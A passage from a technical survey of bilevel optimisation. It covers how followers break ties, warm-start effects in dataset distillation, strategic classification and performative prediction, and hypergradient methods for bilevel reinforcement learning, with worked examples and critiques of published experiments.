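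Such a point may be a poor local minimum of g or lie near a maximum, so it may be far from every best response. The result also covers only "simple" bilevel problems, in which the leader has no variable x and only picks among the minima of a fixed g.

### Optimising predictions instead of weights

Different weights often give the same predictions. In the two-weight example, the training loss is flat in one direction of the weights. As a function of the prediction h = y₁ + y₂, however, the loss is ½(h − x)², which has curvature 1. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore treat the whole prediction function as the follower's variable. Squared error is strongly convex in this function, so the follower has a single best response even if infinitely many sets of weights produce it.

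Implicit differentiation works as before, except that v becomes a function with a value for each input. This function is the only solution to a regression problem, and a second neural network can learn it. This method, FuncID, needs second derivatives only with respect to the model's outputs, which might be ten numbers, instead of its millions of weights. The leader's gradient converges to zero up to an error that depends on how well the two networks fit their functions.

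In one test on images of simple shapes, the task was to learn how an image affects an outcome when a hidden factor, the shape's vertical position, influences both. The leader was a network that predicts the outcome from the image. The follower learned to predict the leader's output from the shape's other properties, which affect the outcome only through the image. The leader was trained to reduce the gap between the follower's prediction and the actual outcome. Over 20 runs with 5,000 training examples, FuncID had a lower test error than DFIV, a specialised method, but the two were comparable with 10,000 examples. Linear-solve and unrolling methods that worked on the weights did notably worse.

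The approach requires costs that depend on the weights only through the predictions, so it does not directly cover tuning a penalty on each weight. The training data must also cover the inputs that affect the leader's cost. The two-weight example does not meet this second condition because the training example fixes the prediction for features (1, 1) but not for (1, 0), and changing variables cannot supply the missing information.

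### How the algorithm selects a response

If the designer does nothing about ties, the training algorithm breaks them. In the two-weight example, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at the best response nearest to its starting point. If it starts from (0, 0), it reaches (x/2, x/2), and the leader's best label is 4. If it starts from (1, 0), the leader's best label is 3.

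A cold start retrains the follower from the same initial weights after every leader update. For quadratic costs, the follower then has exactly one response to each leader choice x, so F is well defined and the pseudoinverse gives its gradient. A warm start continues from the previous weights, so the response also depends on the leader's earlier choices.

Suppose the leader alternates between two training examples, one with features (1, 1) and label 3, the other with features (1, 0) and label 2. A warm-started follower's weights move from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), then to (2, 1.5), (1.75, 1.25) and (2, 1.25), and converge to (2, 1). These final weights fit both examples, although the follower trains on only one at a time. A cold start from (0, 0) on the second example gives (2, 0), which predicts 2 instead of 3 for the first.

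Vicol and colleagues studied this memory in dataset distillation, where the leader designs a tiny artificial dataset so that a model trained on it does well on the original data. In their first experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one per class, and the artificial dataset had only one point per class. With warm starts, the two points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network ended up almost as accurate as one trained on the original data. New networks trained on the final pair of points, or on any earlier pair, did badly.

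The test was repeated on standard image sets, with one or ten artificial images. In a further test, the leader learned to transform 50 training images so that a classifier would do well on a validation set. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained from scratch using the leader's final choice from the warm-start run.

| Task | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
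| MNIST digits, 1 artificial image | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| MNIST digits, 10 artificial images | 89.1% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 1 artificial image | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 artificial images | 46.9% | 59.8% | 8.9% |
| MNIST, learned transformation | 84.9% | 92.8% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, learned transformation | 45.4% | 59.3% | 11.1% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so the leader's final choices from the warm-start runs were almost useless on their own. The information was in the follower's weights. The warm-start scores are also inflated because they measure accuracy on the same data that guided the leader. A designer who plans to keep the trained weights can use warm starts but needs a separate test set. A designer who wants a dataset or settings that other people can train with should use cold starts, or at least check the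 result by retraining.

The effect is not always this strong. In 2016, Luketina and co-authors tuned weight penalties and noise levels with warm starts and found that retraining from scratch gave a better model. Vicol and colleagues suggest that the type of hyperparameter may explain the difference, which is plausible because a weight penalty can carry far less information about the validation data than an artificial image can.

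### When the designer cannot choose

If the follower is an inner training run, the designer can pick the starting weights, add curvature to the objective or select among candidate solutions, and then apply the same rule when training the final model. An outside agent breaks ties in its own way, so using any of these remedies means making an assumption about how the agent behaves.

Suppose a buyer orders x units from a supplier with two equally cheap factories and wants exactly two units to come from the first. This is the two-weight example again. If the supplier splits orders equally, the buyer should order four units. If it fills the first factory before using the second, the buyer should order two. The pseudoinverse gives the correct gradient only in the equal-split case, and the buyer cannot work out which kind of supplier it faces by doing more computation.

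The buyer can look at how the supplier responded to past orders, or break the tie by paying slightly more for units from the first factory. Adding a penalty for departing from current behaviour may also be realistic, since people and firms often change their habits slowly. The buyer has to estimate that penalty from data, whereas a designer tuning a training run can choose it.

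## What does anticipating the response gain when people react to a classifier?

The buyer in the last example faced a single supplier, but a lender's credit model or a spam filter faces thousands of people, each deciding separately whether changing an application or an email is worth the effort. In research on strategic classification, the classifier's designer is the leader and these people are the followers. The leader's true objective is to minimise the share of wrong decisions after everyone has responded.

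Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with 0.5 or more are qualified. Anyone can fake up to 0.2 extra points, but people fake only if it gets them accepted, and only as much as they need. A lender that ignores faking and sets the threshold at 0.5 accepts everyone with a true score of at least 0.3, so it wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. A lender that anticipates faking sets the threshold at 0.7. The applicants who can reach it are exactly those with a true score of at least 0.5, so the lender makes no errors.

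### Why retraining stops short

Many designers would instead start at 0.5 and retrain whenever the data change. At that threshold, everyone with a true score between 0.3 and 0.5 reports exactly 0.5. The lender later learns that these people were unqualified and raises the threshold to 0.51 to exclude them. They then report 0.51, and so do qualified people whose true scores are just below 0.51.

With each step of 0.01, the crowd at the threshold contains more qualified people and fewer unqualified ones. At 0.59, the qualified people in the crowd make up 9% of all applicants and the unqualified people make up 11%. On the current data, a threshold of 0.60 would reject this crowd and also the 1% of applicants who honestly score between 0.59 and 0.60. Errors would appear to fall from 11% to 10%, so the lender raises the threshold. At 0.60, the crowd is half qualified and half unqualified, and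 another step would appear to raise errors from 10% to 11%. Retraining stops there, with 10% of applicants wrongly accepted.

Another step would lower errors to 9%, because 1% of applicants would no longer be able to reach the threshold. Retraining doesn't find this improvement because it treats the reported scores as fixed. The stop at 0.60 also depends on how the program breaks ties. Nobody reports a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so every threshold in that gap fits the data equally well. A program that picked the middle of the gap would return to 0.5 and start raising the threshold again.

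| Threshold | Wrongly accepted | People who fake | Average points a qualified person must fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20%, all unqualified | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 20%, half of them qualified | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20%, all qualified | 0.04 |

The last column shows how the lender's accuracy burdens qualified people. At a threshold of 0.7, qualified people with true scores between 0.5 and 0.7 have to fake a higher score to be accepted, and those who refuse are rejected. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted, and finds a general trade-off between this burden and the institution's accuracy.

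Anticipating people's responses can also encourage real improvement, if people are able to improve as well as fake. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) assume that improving takes more effort than faking but tends to raise the score more. In their model, a firm that anticipates both responses sets a stricter threshold than one that ignores them, and more people choose to improve, even though the firm maximises only its own profit.

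### When the best classifier is easy to find

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made a spam filter the leader and treated all email senders as a single follower. The follower shifts each email's features to lower its spam score, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. Without limits on the features, the best response shifts each email by a multiple of the filter's weight vector, w, and one equation per email determines that multiple. Adding these equations as constraints turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary constrained optimisation problem. This problem is not convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum.

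Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections, split into 80 batches. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard classifier, on 57 batches and significantly worse on 5. Compared with a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, it did significantly better on only 16 batches and significantly worse on 14. Most of the gain therefore came from modelling the senders, and little from treating the filter as the leader. The senders had never encountered the filters, so the test measures how well a filter copes with changes in spam over time, not how spammers would respond to it.

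Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, worked out when the designer can find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently. In their model, rejection is worth −1 to a person and acceptance is worth 1, so a person changes features from a to b only if the cost is below 2. The cost is separable if it has the form

max{0, c₂(b) − c₁(a)},

where every value that c₁ takes is also a value of c₂, so that everyone has a free option. The loan example fits this form if c₁ and c₂ are both ten times the score, since faking 0.2 points then costs 2.

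For separable costs, the designer loses nothing by using a threshold on c₂ alone. The algorithm finds the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on honest labelled examples and raises it by the highest cost that people will accept to fake. In the loan example, it raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting accuracy is within ε of the best that any classifier could achieve after people respond. The running time and the number of examples are polynomial for any rule that determines who is qualified, even one that is computationally hard to learn, because faking blurs the fine distinctions that a more complicated classifier could draw. The bound on the number of examples is conservative, at about 400,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

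If the cost of changing one's features is the minimum of k separable cost functions, a similar algorithm works, but its running time grows like mᵏ for m examples. Any cost function on a finite population can be written this way, though k may be as large as the square of the population size.

The problem is hard for general costs. Suppose the population consists of N equally likely points with known correct labels, and the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Hardt and colleagues prove that computing the best achievable accuracy to within 1/N^η is NP-hard for every constant η > 0. Their proof uses only two nonzero costs, 1.5 and 2.5. Points can gain from moves that cost 1.5 but not from moves that cost 2.5, so each point has a list of worthwhile moves, and these lists encode a logical formula. The theorem does not rule out an efficient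 method that gets within a fixed tolerance, such as 1%.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that the problem can be hard even for linear classifiers. Minimising errors on the training data after people respond is NP-hard if the value they place on acceptance can vary arbitrarily. This holds even if everyone has the same squared-distance cost function and a straight boundary could perfectly separate the data before people respond. The problem becomes tractable if everyone has the same cost function and those who should be rejected want acceptance at least as much as those who should be accepted.

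These results assume that people know the classifier exactly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that they know only the probability of each classifier the designer might be using. Computing their best response is then intractable in general. The designer can sometimes improve accuracy by revealing a few facts about the classifier, because these may help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same.

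### Stable models and optimal models

Some predictions change the outcome they predict. If a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts that they are likely to default, default becomes more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats this and strategic classification as cases of one problem. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after the designer deploys a model θ. The performative risk is the average loss of θ on D(θ), which is the leader's true objective, F.

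A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. In strategic classification, this model is the leader's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one produces. Retraining can stop only at a stable model. In the loan example, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 are both stable, but only 0.7 is optimal.

In an example from the paper, the stable and optimal models differ even though everything is smooth. Each person has a feature of +1 or −1. For people with +1, the model predicts that the outcome has probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, so a higher prediction makes the outcome more likely. For people with −1, the predicted probability is ½ − θ and the true one is ½ − μ − εθ. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the results for people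 with +1 are as follows.

| Model | θ | Predicted probability | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts the correct probability, while the optimal model predicts one that is too extreme. The extreme prediction lowers the loss because it pushes the true probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A designer who wants correct probabilities should therefore prefer the stable model here.

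In this example, retraining approaches the stable model quickly, with θ going from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248. Perdomo and colleagues give general conditions for such convergence. Suppose the loss has curvature of at least γ in θ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data changes. Suppose also that changing θ by one unit moves the data by an average distance of at most s. If s is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most sβ/γ.

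Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A designer who minimises squared error then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is ½. If the loss is linear in θ, retraining can alternate between two extremes no matter how weakly people respond.

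If the loss is strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data move, every stable model lies within 2Ls/γ of every optimal one. Anticipating the response therefore gains little when people respond weakly. These theorems don't cover the loan example because a count of errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on records of 18,357 borrowers who could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy to change. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged when borrowers responded weakly, even though none of the tests met its theoretical condition. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary. Designers in practice stop retraining once the updates to the weights become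 small, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Under this rule, a designer would accept the threshold of 0.6 in the loan example, where 10% of decisions are wrong.

### Why a person's response jumps

A designer with many features and a neural network cannot just add 0.2 to a threshold, and would normally train by gradient descent. This is difficult because each person's response is discontinuous. Someone with a true score of 0.45 reports whatever the threshold is, up to 0.65. If the threshold rises above 0.65, acceptance is out of reach and the person goes back to reporting 0.45.

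While this person is faking, the reported score rises at the same rate as the threshold, so the margin between them stays at zero and its derivative is zero. At a threshold of 0.65, the person gives up and the margin drops suddenly to −0.2. In a large population, F still changes smoothly between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, because a few people give up at each small step. But F falls entirely because of these sudden drops, which a gradient computed person by person leaves out.

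For a linear classifier with score h(a) = wᵀa + b₀ and a cost that depends on distance, the response has an exact formula. A rejected person moves to the nearest point on the boundary, a − w·h(a)/‖w‖², if the cost of moving there is below 2, and otherwise stays at a. The designer therefore doesn't need to solve the follower's problem, but the response still jumps where the cost reaches 2.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, made training possible by building a differentiable version of the response into the model as a layer. Their later paper, *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), gives a simple example of such smoothing. Instead of switching the exact move on or off, it multiplies the move by a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. People one unit from the boundary, in the middle of the range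 where faking is worthwhile, then move 73% of the way, and those three units away, who should not move, go 5% of the way. The gradient is defined everywhere, but the formula never moves anyone more than 73% of the way, so no simulated person reaches the boundary.

Under another surrogate, people maximise their score h minus the cost, although they care only about acceptance. With a linear classifier and a squared-distance cost, everyone then shifts by the same amount, as in the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) point out in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* that this surrogate wrongly predicts that some people will move further past the boundary than they need to and that others will not fake even though they would benefit.

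Their alternative keeps the accept-or-reject decision and looks for the cheapest change that gets a person accepted. It minimises c(a, b) subject to h(b) ≥ τ, for a small positive τ, and c(a, b) < 2. The two constraints get multipliers λ and μ, which gives the Lagrangian

c(a, b) − λ(h(b) − τ) + μ(c(a, b) − 2).

The program adjusts b to lower this quantity and adjusts λ and μ to raise it, keeping λ and μ non-negative. If the resulting change gains acceptance at a cost below 2, the program keeps it. Otherwise it leaves the person's features as they were. This method also works for neural networks, although the program may find only a local optimum.

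### The full gradient in experiments

In June 2026, Geary, Gao and Gouk added an implicit gradient by differentiating the KKT conditions of this problem (*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*). They compared it with retraining by gradient steps, which recomputes everyone's response but omits the response term.

In theory, the response term should not help much. Someone who fakes successfully usually ends up exactly at h(b) = τ, just inside the boundary. If the network's weights change slightly, the person moves so that h(b) equals τ again, and the loss stays the same. The response term therefore cancels the direct term, as it did for the person with a score of 0.45, and successful fakers contribute nothing to an exact gradient. The experiments only approximated the gradient, using a truncated Neumann series and few steps to find each response, so the cancellation was probably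 incomplete. It is therefore hard to say why the full gradient would do better.

The table shows the accuracy of neural networks after people respond.

| Dataset | Ignoring faking | Retraining, score-based response | Retraining, Lagrangian response | Full gradient | Printed error for full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | **85.5%** | ±0.8 |
| Credit card default | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.2% | **82.5%** | ±0.5 |
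| Employee | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% | **76.9%** | ±1.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 56.4% | 60.8% | **64.2%** | ±0.8 |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | **96.0%** | ±0.3 |
| HR analytics | 78.8% | **80.3%** | 78.7% | 78.2% | ±0.7 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 63.6% | **86.0%** | 64.5% | ±0.5 |
| Statlog | **71.0%** | 68.0% | 69.5% | **71.0%** | ±3.2 |
| Water quality | 60.1% | 57.6% | 58.3% | **62.3%** | ±2.1 |

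The full gradient is best on six datasets, ties with ignoring faking on one and loses on two. On three of its wins (credit card default, Employee and water quality), the lead over the runner-up is within the printed errors. These errors are also too small. The paper labels them 95% intervals, but all four Statlog accuracies are multiples of half a percent, which suggests 200 test cases. With 200 cases, the printed ±3.2 is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Doubling the errors leaves clear wins only on bank churn and Give Me Some Credit, with Houses borderline. The errors also leave out the variation from retraining the networks.

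Geary and colleagues describe the full gradient as consistently better, but on Mobile c36 it trails Lagrangian retraining by 21.5 points, more than all its leads on the other datasets combined. Averaged over the nine datasets, the full gradient scores 75.7%, Lagrangian retraining 76.5% and ignoring faking 73.8%. Without Mobile c36, the averages are 77.1%, 75.3% and 75.2% respectively. The full gradient may therefore be worth trying, but a designer should compare it with plain retraining on each new problem.

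All the responses are simulated, and every feature can be faked, even in the water-quality data. Geary and colleagues set the cost so that about half the data points could get past a linear classifier. On linear classifiers trained on the original data, the Lagrangian program found successful changes for only 0.3% to 38% of points, so it probably missed many. It still found more than the score-based response did on all nine linear classifiers and on eight of the nine neural networks. The reported accuracies depend on the responses that these two programs found.

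Training a classifier to anticipate faking can also reduce its accuracy when people are honest. In the 2025 experiments with a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, retraining with Lagrangian responses raised accuracy under faking from 50.0% to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 73.6% to 62.5%.

### When the people lead

The designer leads only if people have time to adapt to a model before it changes. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of updates decides who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by adapting to it. If it retrains every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do better by choosing emails that will lead to a favourable filter after retraining. Ride-hailing drivers have similarly logged off together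 until the pricing algorithm raised fares.

A designer who updates slowly can find its best commitment without a model of how people respond. It deploys slightly altered versions of its classifier, waits for people to adapt to each, and moves towards those with lower losses. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, if F is convex and people adapt fully each time, the average excess loss over T deployments shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Making this bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many deployments, which few real institutions could manage.

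Leading is not always better for the designer. In one of their examples, people can raise a feature by up to B to increase the outcome that a linear regression predicts for them. The true effect of the feature is 1, its variance is 1, and the model multiplies the feature by a weight θ. If everyone adds m, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + m²), so the more people fake, the less the model relies on the feature.

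Suppose B = 2. When the designer leads, people add the full 2 because the weight is already fixed. The designer anticipates this and sets the weight to 0.2, so people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the designer's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable noise. When people lead, they add only 1 because they know that more faking will lower the weight. The designer responds with a weight of 0.5. People then gain 0.5 and the designer's excess loss falls to 0.25, so both are better off than when the designer leads.

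This example depends on the regression having no constant term. Everyone adds the same amount, so a designer who could subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel the faking completely, whoever led. The paper's second example, logistic regression, is more convincing because only people in the negative class fake, and subtracting a constant cannot undo that. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse in this second example when the people lead. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when B was 2 and at most half the people were in the positive class. When B was 1, or when 90% of people were in the positive class, the order of play made no difference in the long run.

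## What changes when the follower is a reinforcement learner?

The borrowers and email senders of the previous section each made a single choice. Many followers instead make a long series of choices, each affecting the later ones. For example, a warehouse robot finds its way around a building that a designer has laid out, and a household decides every month how much to work and spend under taxes that a government sets. The best response for such a follower is a pattern of behaviour, which it usually learns by trial and error.

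The standard model of the follower's problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the follower is in some state s, takes an action b and receives a reward. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The follower's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is below 1. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy from experience. Many estimate V(s), the expected total from state s onwards, and Q(s, b), the same total if the follower takes action b first.

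The leader can change the follower's rewards, for example with side payments, or the environment's dynamics, for example by moving a wall. It can also act alongside the follower, so that its policy becomes part of the follower's environment. In most papers on these problems, the leader maximises its expected return, J(x) = −F(x).

### Why the follower's problem is not convex

When the follower maximises, concavity takes the place of convexity, but the follower's expected reward is generally not concave in its policy. Suppose it earns 1 if it turns right at both of two junctions and 0 otherwise. If it turns right with probability p at the first and q at the second, its expected reward is pq. This is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), but only ¼ halfway between them, where a concave function would be at least ½. The PL condition also fails, because both slopes are zero at (0, 0) even though no policy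 is worse. Turning right more often at one junction does not increase the reward there, since the follower always turns left at the other.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, note that the follower's problem stays non-convex even with strongly convex regularisation. Researchers have proved only a weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for it, with a constant that depends on the policy.

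A follower that only maximises reward can also switch abruptly between actions. The usual remedy is to add β times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. Entropy measures randomness, and is zero if the follower always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The best policy is then a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, b)/β).

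This policy is unique and changes smoothly with x, despite the lack of concavity. Yang and colleagues start from the equation that the best values satisfy:

V(s) = β log Σ_b exp[(r(s, b) + γ · expected V of the next state)/β].

If two guesses at V differ by at most δ, the right-hand sides differ by at most γδ, so repeated substitution converges to a single solution. Differentiating this equation gives a linear system, as before, but with I − γP in place of the follower's Hessian, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the follower's policy. I − γP is always invertible, and its inverse is the Neumann series I + γP + γ²P² + …, in which each term corresponds to one step further ahead. The leader can therefore estimate the sum from the follower's trajectories through the environment, without second derivatives.

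### One state and two actions

Suppose the follower makes one choice between A and B. B earns it 1, while A earns it only a bonus x from the leader. A is worth 4 to the leader and B is worth nothing. If π is the probability of A, then

π = 1/(1 + e^((1 − x)/β)) and J(x) = π(4 − x).

The slope of J is −π + π(1 − π)(4 − x)/β. The direct term, −π, is the effect of raising the bonus while the follower's behaviour stays fixed. The second term, the response term, is the effect of the resulting change in the follower's behaviour. At x = 1 and β = ½, π is ½, the direct term is −½ and the response term is 1.5, so the leader should raise the bonus. A leader that ignored the response term would cut the bonus to zero, because the direct term is always negative.

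| β | Slope of J at x = 0 | Best bonus | Leader's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.32 | 2.58 |
| 0, with ties broken for the leader | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A large β makes the follower too random to steer cheaply. A small one brings back the flat stretch next to a jump.

With many states, the gradient has the same two parts. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

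∇J = direct term + (1/β) · E[Σₜ γᵗ B(sₜ, bₜ) ∇Q(sₜ, bₜ)],

where E is the average over the follower's behaviour and this γ is the leader's discount factor. The benefit B(s, b) is the leader's expected return if the follower takes action b in state s, minus the leader's average over the follower's actions there. ∇Q is the rate at which the leader's choice changes the action's value to the follower. The leader thus gains by raising the value of actions that benefit it. In the example at x = 1, A has a benefit of 1.5 and B of −1.5, and a higher bonus raises only the value of A. The average product is 0.75, and dividing by β gives 1.5 again.

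To find ∇Q, the leader follows the path after the action and adds up two kinds of terms:

- γᵗ∇r(sₜ, bₜ), the change in the follower's reward at each step
- γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁)∇log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ), the relative change in the probability p of each move, weighted by the follower's value of the state it reaches.

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* for leaders that change rewards, dynamics or both. The follower's value V appears only in the second kind of term, which is zero if the leader doesn't change the dynamics. A leader that only adds bonuses to the follower's reward therefore needs to know β, which sets how strongly the follower reacts to them, but not the rest of that reward.

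### What each method must know

The response term is the covariance, across the follower's actions, between an action's value to the leader and the change in its value to the follower, ∇Q. Computing a covariance requires subtracting the average from only one of the two quantities, and it can be either one. HPGD (Thoma et al.) subtracts the average from ∇Q, and needs several runs that start in the same state with different actions to estimate that average. BC-HG (Kudo et al.) subtracts the average from the leader's values instead, so ordinary runs are enough.

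| Method | What the leader changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | Rewards | Follower's reward function and second derivatives |
| Penalty-based (PBRL) | Rewards or dynamics | Follower's reward function |
| SoBiRL | Rewards | Follower's reward function, repeated visits to the same states |
| HPGD | Rewards, dynamics or starting states | Follower's reward function, repeated visits or runs from chosen states |
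| BC-HG | Rewards, dynamics or its own policy | Follower's reward function, policy and values |
| RE-HG | Dynamics or its own policy | Observed runs, known reward features, and the dynamics or a simulator |

The table combines comparisons from Thoma and colleagues and from *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RE-HG. For HPGD and BC-HG, the entry "reward function" is too strict when the leader only adds bonuses, for the reason above. According to Yang and colleagues, who developed SoBiRL, PARL also assumes an invertible Hessian and a PL condition with one constant for all policies, which the two-junction follower violates. The penalty-based method avoids both assumptions, but it converges more slowly as the penalty weight grows.

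HPGD works with any learning algorithm that brings the follower close to its best response. If the leader can control the follower's training, Thoma and colleagues stop training at a random point, usually early, and give the rare long runs extra weight so that the gradient estimate has the same average as with full training. For an error of about 1/32, this cuts the follower's expected training from roughly 10,000 steps to 100, ignoring constants, but makes the estimate noisier.

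The main test of HPGD is a grid of four rooms. The leader places penalties on cells to steer the follower through a marked cell, but placing them also lowers the leader's own reward. With β = 0.001 and the smallest weight on that reduction, HPGD scored 0.91, while a method that computes the exact gradient from a full model scored 0.58. The exact method had converged to a solution that hardly diverted the follower on one of its two tasks, and the noise in HPGD's estimates probably helped it escape such a solution. Across all nine settings, though, HPGD was clearly ahead in two and the exact method in five.

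Kudo and colleagues used a similar grid with 104 states and only 100 runs per update. BC-HG did best at all three values of β. HPGD without extra runs got worse as β fell, because the follower then rarely tries different actions in the same state. At β = 0.001, this version of HPGD placed no penalties, like a leader stuck at x = 0 in the bonus example. One version of HPGD differed from BC-HG only in which quantity it measured relative to the average, so that difference explains the gap between their results.

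In another test, the leader profits whenever the follower visits one particular state, and chooses whether to reward or penalise each visit. The leader using BC-HG learned to reward about 53% of visits, and the follower chose to visit almost every time. Leaders that ignored the response term rewarded about 40%, and the follower chose to visit only 47% of the time.

### Inferring the follower's rewards

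A leader that changes the dynamics needs the follower's values, but it can rarely access them directly. Kusaka and colleagues infer them from observed behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. This is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot can stay put, which is worth 0, or take a road that leads to a charging dock with probability x and to an empty yard otherwise. At x = ½, the leader finds that taking the road is worth 1 to the robot. The robot may value the dock at 2 and the road itself at 0, or it may value the road itself at 1 and the dock at 0. It would behave the same way at x = ½ in either case. But the value of taking the road rises by 2 for each unit of x in the first case and stays constant in the second, so the leader's gradient differs.

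This ambiguity is called potential-based shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because all the added terms except the one at the start cancel along any path. In the example, Φ is 2 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, if we ignore discounting. Shaping is harmless when a single agent learns in a fixed environment. But it changes the follower's value from V to V − Φ, and the leader multiplies that value by the change in the dynamics, so the −Φ term can bias the leader's gradient by any amount.

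A second observation can distinguish between the two explanations. At x = 0.8, the road is worth 1.6 under the first and still 1 under the second. In a bilevel problem, such observations arrive without extra effort because every leader update changes the dynamics the follower responds to.

Kusaka and colleagues prove when this is enough. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights ω. In the example, the features are taking the road and reaching the dock. For the leader's k-th choice, a matrix Σₖ measures how much the expected future features differ between the follower's actions. A change in the weights that affects all actions in a state equally does not change behaviour, so the inferred weights ωₖ may be wrong in that direction. The method adds up the equations Σₖω = Σₖωₖ over all the leader's choices so far, which leaves only errors that do not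 change behaviour under any of the resulting dynamics. If the sum of the matrices has rank d, the solution is the true ω. If the features can represent a constant reward, rank d − 1 is enough. The inferred reward may then be off by a constant, but this shifts all values equally and cancels out of the leader's gradient. If the leader's updates never vary the dynamics in some relevant way, the bias can remain.

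With limited data, directions that should carry no information appear to carry a little. RE-HG therefore discards every direction in which Σₖ is below a threshold. The paper's convergence guarantee covers a variant that computes Σₖ from separate or earlier data, not the algorithm used in the experiments.

In the first main experiment, the leader can trap the follower in a loop that rewards the leader and penalises the follower. A leader without the response term always trapped the follower, which learned to stay away. RE-HG learned to let the follower pass, as did an oracle that knew the true rewards and dynamics. RE-HG's return was 20.75, close to the 21.46 achieved by a method that infers one reward jointly from all the stored runs.

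The hardest test is a simulated building with eight zones. The follower controls the heating and cooling, and the leader sets the insulation and airflow. The follower's objective gives the most weight to an office that has no heating or cooling of its own. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Leader's gradient | Return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| Direct term only | −153.2 |
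| Oracle, response term scaled down | −155.3 to −154.2 |
| Oracle, best alternative learning rate | −170.5 |

The exact gradient did worse than no response term at all. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the follower's extreme concern for one office makes the response term so large that it overwhelms the direct term. When they reduced the weight on that office from 30 to 20 or 10, the exact gradient did much better. RE-HG discards poorly measured directions, which also smooths the gradient. Its advantage here comes from this smoothing, which led it to a better local optimum, rather than from a more accurate gradient. A version that inferred the reward only once, at the start, produced gradients of length up to 10⁷, compared with about 10 for RE-HG, and did much worse.

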